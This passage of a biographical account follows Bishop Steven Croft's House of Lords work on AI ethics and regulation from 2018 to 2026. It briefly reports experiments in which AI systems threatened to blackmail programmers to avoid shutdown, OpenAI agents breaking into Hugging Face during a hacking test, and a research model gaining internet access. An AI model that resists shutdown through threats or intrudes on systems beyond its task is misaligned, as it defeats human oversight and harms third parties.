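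The committee asked the government to bring its definition into line with other countries' within eight months. In June 2018 the ministry replied that it had no plans to change it. Clement-Jones called this "deeply worrying" in the November debate.

### Principles without enforcement

Several witnesses had warned the committee about voluntary codes. Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, argued that they could not work because people had not agreed what was acceptable and each company would interpret the rules differently. He thought only legislation would work. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia struggled to say how the company made sure staff followed its ethical principles, and said that as a technologist this was not his "core thinking". Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor, was more hopeful because she expected customers to prefer companies that could show they took ethics seriously.

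The committee tried to answer the objection without a new law. It proposed that an outside body, such as the government's planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), check whether signatories kept to the code. The body could withdraw its seal of approval in extreme cases, and the code might later become the basis for statutory regulation.

This would have given companies that wanted the seal some reason to follow the code, but it would not have affected companies that never signed, and Lynch's objection is strongest for those. The government did not commit to the code either, and it put off the Centre's work programme until after a consultation.

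### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Croft had a chance to pursue the idea from inside the Centre when he joined its board. The UK Government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* is dated Tuesday 20 November 2018 and gives the start of his two-year term as 26 November. His diocese's website gives the date of the minister's announcement as "Tuesday 18 November", but that day was a Sunday. The announcement came a day after the Lords debated the committee's report. In Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the Labour peer Lord Stevenson complains that the news would have been useful in that debate.

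The Centre's job was to look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, set out good practice, and advise ministers where they needed new policy or regulation, but it had no power to regulate. Roger Taylor, who had founded a healthcare data company, chaired the board. Its members included Baroness Rock, who had also sat on the AI Select Committee, and Kriti Sharma of Sage, who had told that committee that ethical principles would not work if each company wrote its own. The Centre's first two projects were on online targeting and bias in decisions made by algorithms.

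Croft served for three years, so he stayed beyond his first term. *Bishop Steven Croft On Keeping Humanity at the Centre of New Technology*, a February 2021 episode of the podcast *Big Tech*, still introduces him as a board member.

The Centre did not adopt the code that the Lords had wanted it to promote. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles* (2020) reports that Croft told the House it had "informally adopted" the OECD principles, and that these should become the reference point for all its work. The Centre had used them, for example, to identify the ethical problems with online targeting. Croft mentioned the Lords' five principles only as an earlier suggestion. He seems to have cared more that the Centre had a shared set of principles than that it used his.

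Croft had hoped that the Centre would oversee and co-ordinate work across different sectors, but by July 2023 he was disappointed. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on development of advanced Artificial* (2023) quotes his complaint that the Centre had begun well but "was never established on an independent legal footing", and had drifted away from the centre of the government's thinking.

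SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018) described the Centre as having a statutory footing, but Parliament never passed an Act to establish it. Viscount Camrose, the minister, tried to reassure Croft that the government still worked with its "colleagues across government", including the Centre. His answer tended to support Croft's point, because it described the Centre as part of government rather than as an independent adviser. In February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which removed "ethics" from its title.

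### From good practice to regulation

In his November 2018 speech, Croft said the proposed code answered requests for a stronger role for government and civil society, "not necessarily to regulate but to benchmark and encourage good practice". In May 2022 he went through the five principles again and said the government had done least about education. Under the first principle, he called for fair sharing of the wealth AI creates, of power and of access to information, which he said "simply will not happen without national and international regulation and investment".

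In 2018 Croft was explaining the position of a committee that had rejected AI-specific regulation for the time being, but he had already written in his own blog post that April that "regulation and monitoring" would be needed for the next generation of developers. He thought the current generation was mostly very ethical. By February 2020 he saw an "urgent need for creative regulation" and said that parts of the public sector's use of algorithms felt like the wild west. He did not want a single AI regulator, though, and preferred rules suited to each field, such as policing or social work.

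Croft came to expect less from principles alone. The Lords Liaison Committee, which followed up the 2018 report, had also lost patience. It wanted the government to stop deciding what the ethics were and start instilling them in AI systems, according to UK Parliament's *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020).

In the 2022 speech, Croft also returned to inequality, which the committee had cut from the code. He treated it as part of the common good and said that here regulation was indispensable. A company can promise to explain its decisions, but it has little reason to share its profits or power unless a government makes it. He also asked for a United Nations treaty to limit "killer robots of all kinds", and later backed binding AI law in the UK.

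## Calls for binding AI law and slower development, 2022–2026

The Online Safety Bill reached the House of Lords in January 2023. It would require social media companies and search engines to deal with illegal content and protect children, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the rules. They would be binding, unlike the AI code that Croft's committee proposed in 2018, which companies could have ignored. Croft raised online harms and disinformation at second reading, the debate on a bill's general purpose, according to *House of Lords*, the Diocese of Oxford's list of his speeches.

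The bill became law that October, but it was unclear how far it covered chatbots. In March 2026 Baroness Kidron, a non-party peer who campaigns for children's rights online, proposed amendments to another bill to make chatbot providers assess the risks of their products. She wanted to make it an offence to supply any chatbot that had not had a risk assessment. Croft supported her, saying he had followed chatbots for a year and saw a "tsunami of harm" coming, as quoted in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about UK Steel Industry* (2026). The government took powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the law, but only to deal with illegal content such as sexual images of children.

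Croft's researcher, Dr Simon Cross, worked on AI and ethics for the Diocese of Oxford for seven years and left as Croft was retiring, according to the diocese's *Looking back on seven years of AI and ethics*.

### The precautionary principle

On 24 July 2023 Croft asked the government to commit to the precautionary principle, the rule that a risk of serious harm justifies restraint before the harm is proved. He wanted it as a "counterweight to the unrestrained development of technology". Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate* (2023) reports that he cited Pope John Paul II's 1979 argument that technology requires a matching development of morals, which always seems to be left behind. If that is right, a government that waits for proof of harm will usually act too late.

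The principle doesn't specify how likely or serious the harm has to be, or how to weigh the harm restraint can do, such as delaying a useful medicine. Croft did not set a threshold in 2023. In October 2025 he invoked the principle again, asking ministers to defend it in a United Nations recommendation on neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity).

By December 2025 his requests were more specific: a watchdog for AI in the public sector and minimum testing standards for AI companies, according to *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation*, by the Christian campaigning charity CARE. He listed risks to mental health and the environment, and the risk that more general AI would not serve the good of humanity. He thought the government "seems to be moving away from regulation".

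Compulsory tests would give the principle some practical effect, because a company would have to produce evidence about its system before anyone could show that the system had harmed people. The watchdog also marked a change in Croft's position, since a single body for the whole public sector is partway to the single regulator he had opposed in 2020.

### What he signed

By then Croft supported ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. More than a hundred politicians from the UK's four legislatures had backed its statement, including Viscount Camrose, who as minister had answered Croft in the July 2023 debate.

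ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. Its signatories recall that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They say that specialised AI helps science, medicine and public services, but that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". They ask the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto.

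Croft's signature on the statement is good evidence that he wanted a binding law, but it isn't evidence that he wanted a ban on superintelligence. The statement does not ask for a ban, and someone could sign it believing that compulsory testing or licensing would be enough. ControlAI seeks a ban, and Lord Goldsmith, another supporter, has called for an international agreement to prohibit the development of superintelligence until people know how to contain it. Croft did not call for a prohibition in his main speeches of 2026.

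The Bishop of Hereford, who signed the same statement, went further and told the Lords on 29 January 2026 that an international moratorium was "the only safe way forward", as quoted in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026). He argued that good decisions require wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and that intelligence alone can lead to very bad ones. He mentioned experiments in which AI systems threatened to blackmail their programmers to avoid being switched off. His moratorium would last until developers could build wisdom and love into machines and shut the machines down safely. Engineers could test whether a machine shuts down safely, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish that it has wisdom and love, so the moratorium might never end.

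### The question about superintelligence

Three days before Hereford's speech, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, answered a question about plans to regulate superintelligent AI. She said people still disagreed about what it was and whether it was achievable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Croft raised the subject on 19 May in the debate on the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the coming session. He complained of a "massive hole" in policy on online safety and on the government's relationship with technology companies, and asked, "Where are the laws binding development on superintelligent AI?" He now wanted legislation on superintelligence, which the 2018 principles had left out, but he did not specify whether the law should forbid development or set conditions for it.

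Baroness Smith of Malvern replied that existing expert regulators covered most AI systems "at the point of use" (Church in Parliament, *King's Speech Debate*, 2026). Under this approach, the medical regulator deals with AI that diagnoses patients and the financial regulator with AI that approves loans. There is a good case for this, because the same model can write a birthday message or recommend a drug dose, and a medical regulator knows much more about drug doses than a general AI regulator would. Ministers can still add rules where they find evidence of harm, as they did for chatbots. Croft's own position in 2020 was close to this.

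The approach works less well for harm that happens before anybody uses the product. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills (described by the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The agents had no customer, so there was no point of use. For the most advanced systems, Smith relied on the AI Security Institute, a government body that works with developers to find weaknesses in their models. This depends much more on the developers' goodwill than a binding law would.

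### Work

In 2025 the Diocese of Oxford invited 100 young people, mostly sixth-formers, to its clergy conference to talk about what worried them. AI and technology were their top concern, most often because of what AI might do to their careers. That September Croft asked ministers whether they knew of American research on entry-level jobs and whether they would commission their own.

The following February he asked what practical steps the government was taking to ensure "that we are not working for algorithms". Lord Leong named none in the exchange, which is recorded in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about ensuring value of humanity* (2026). He answered that people had coped with fifty years of new technology, and that a phone is now more powerful than the computer that sent men to the moon.

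Croft made his fullest argument about work on 5 June 2026, in a debate on AI and society that the Archbishop of Canterbury had called. He argued that companies were developing AI mainly for profit, and that this reduced people to consumers or to "units of production" filling the gaps that machines leave. He objected to Elon Musk predicting that AI would end jobs "as if that is a good thing". Croft agreed with Pope Leo that people need work to mature and find fulfilment, so an income without a job would not be enough. He asked for investment in entry-level jobs and a more human way of handling job applications. He also wanted new public institutions, and gave the BBC as an example of how Britain had responded to a new technology a century earlier.

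Lord Markham, a Conservative, replied that nobody a hundred years ago could have foreseen software engineers or personal trainers. According to Church in Parliament, he argued that technology had made people richer, that they spent the spare money on things like gyms, which created new kinds of work, and that the jobs of 2050 may be just as hard to imagine.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the amount of work is fixed, but a weaker one to Croft, whose sixth-formers will need jobs long before 2050. Markham's examples also involve technologies that could not learn to do the new jobs themselves.

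Studies published later in 2026 give Croft some support. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount had not discernibly fallen. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

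Croft had spoken of "vast reductions in the workforce" in warehouses, call centres, transport, coding and entry-level professional jobs. The studies do not show reductions that large. They are more consistent with employers hiring fewer beginners, as the sixth-formers feared, and the Canadian result suggests that AI is not the only cause. Lloyd had been similarly cautious in the June debate, saying that AI might be changing hiring in some occupations and that a new government unit was tracking its effects on jobs and wages.

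### The argument from sovereignty

Croft gave his last speech in the Lords on Thursday 23 July 2026, in a debate on technology policy and national sovereignty called by Kidron. The Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop Steven urged governments to regulate artificial intelligence* gives the date as 24 July, but the speakers' list from Lords Whips (2026) is for the 23rd, and the diocese's transcript also points to that Thursday.

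He first attributed almost all of the acceleration in AI to companies having invested so much that they need enormous returns very soon. He then argued that the speed is harmful in itself, whatever any particular system does, because the public has no time to develop trust, new jobs have no time to grow where old ones disappear, and councils and governments cannot build up the capacity to cope. He said a responsible slowdown could come "only from two sources", individual states and states acting together. Britain should therefore, he argued, set a clear standard for judging each new development and investment, and be willing to slow AI "to a manageable pace". The full text is in the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*.

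Commercial pressure only partly explains the speed. Croft had spoken in May of international competition to develop general AI, and governments are competing too. Britain had a £500 million fund for its own AI start-ups and was speeding up data centre construction. A week before Croft spoke, the government had answered a question about AI legislation by promising a "regulation for growth" bill. Markham had warned in May about the consequences of being stuck in the "AI slow lane".

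This is awkward for Croft because he wanted to give the power to slow AI development to governments that were already speeding it up. Lord Holmes gave an example in the same debate (*Digital and Technology Policy*). Andy Burnham's new government had just abolished the science and technology department, as *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports. Holmes complained that the reorganisation had put the AI Security Institute in an office also responsible for getting government to use more technology, and he did not trust the same people to both test and promote AI.

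Croft's argument about institutions was stronger. Labour had promised binding regulation in 2024, but two years later there was still no AI bill. That delay could be a reason for Parliament to work faster rather than for AI development to slow down. Faster lawmaking would help with regulation, but it wouldn't make people trust the technology sooner.

Two AI companies soon provided a partial counterexample to his claim that only states can slow AI. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said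 it was for security and alignment work.

So companies can slow themselves down without a government order. But *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if this modelled estimate is several times too low, a pause by one company does very little while its rivals carry on, which is close to Croft's argument.

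The same reasoning counts against one of Croft's two sources, because a country that slows AI by itself is in much the same position as a company that does. Britain could restrict what people use in Britain, and it has some power over Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, but most leading developers are abroad. The United States has more power. Earlier that summer it had put export controls on Anthropic's new models, and Kidron warned that this showed how vulnerable Britain was because of its dependence on American technology.

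The remaining option is for countries to act together, and in July Croft asked what Britain was doing to build a coalition. A month earlier, the government had listed its work through AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and other countries' security institutes. It described the aim as secure and responsible development, but none of this work commits anyone to slowing down.

### What sovereignty means

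Lloyd, the minister listed to answer the July debate, had said on 1 June that the government defined sovereignty as having the "capability, access and influence" to make technology serve the country's interests (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On that definition, Britain becomes more sovereign when it funds a successful AI company or secures access to a foreign model. Croft used the word to mean the authority to set the terms and pace of development. A country could have many AI companies and still lack sovereignty in his sense if it were never willing to require them to delay development.

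Holmes argued in the debate that no country, not even the United States or China, controls every layer of its technology, and that none needs to. He wanted the government to choose one definition of sovereignty and stick to it. Croft had already conceded that there were "no absolutes". A state can regulate a product without being able to make it. The United States, for example, sets rules for imported cars without making all its own. But dependence weakens a government's bargaining position if the supplier can threaten to withdraw something the country relies on.

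Croft was right that Britain had no clear standard. According to the House of Lords Library (2026) briefing for the debate, the country has no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty and builds up its own capabilities in areas such as AI while relying on international collaboration.

By September peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, which would be the kind of brake Croft wanted. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the objection that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology. Meanwhile, Kidron proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would set "red lines" for the most advanced AI.

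### Retirement

Croft had announced on 18 November 2025 that he would retire the following July. He laid down his crozier, the staff that represents a bishop's office, at a service in Christ Church Cathedral on 31 May 2026. Sources give both 4 July and 31 July as his retirement date. The later date seems more likely, because he still had his seat in the Lords on 23 July.

The Bishop of Dorchester was to take over his duties until there was a new Bishop of Oxford. According to the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop Steven announces his retirement*, a commission interviews candidates and recommends one to the King through the Prime Minister; its members are the two archbishops, six people elected nationally and six from the diocese. The Church does not appear to have named a successor by early December 2026.

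Croft planned to keep writing on Substack. Other bishops continued to raise AI in the Lords that autumn, as extracts in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Peterborough speaks in debate on effects and risks of AI* (2026) show. The Bishop of Norwich asked about data centres' water use in a drought, the Bishop of Hereford wanted the government's elections bill to deal with deepfakes, and the Bishop of Peterborough spoke about preparing teachers for AI in schools.
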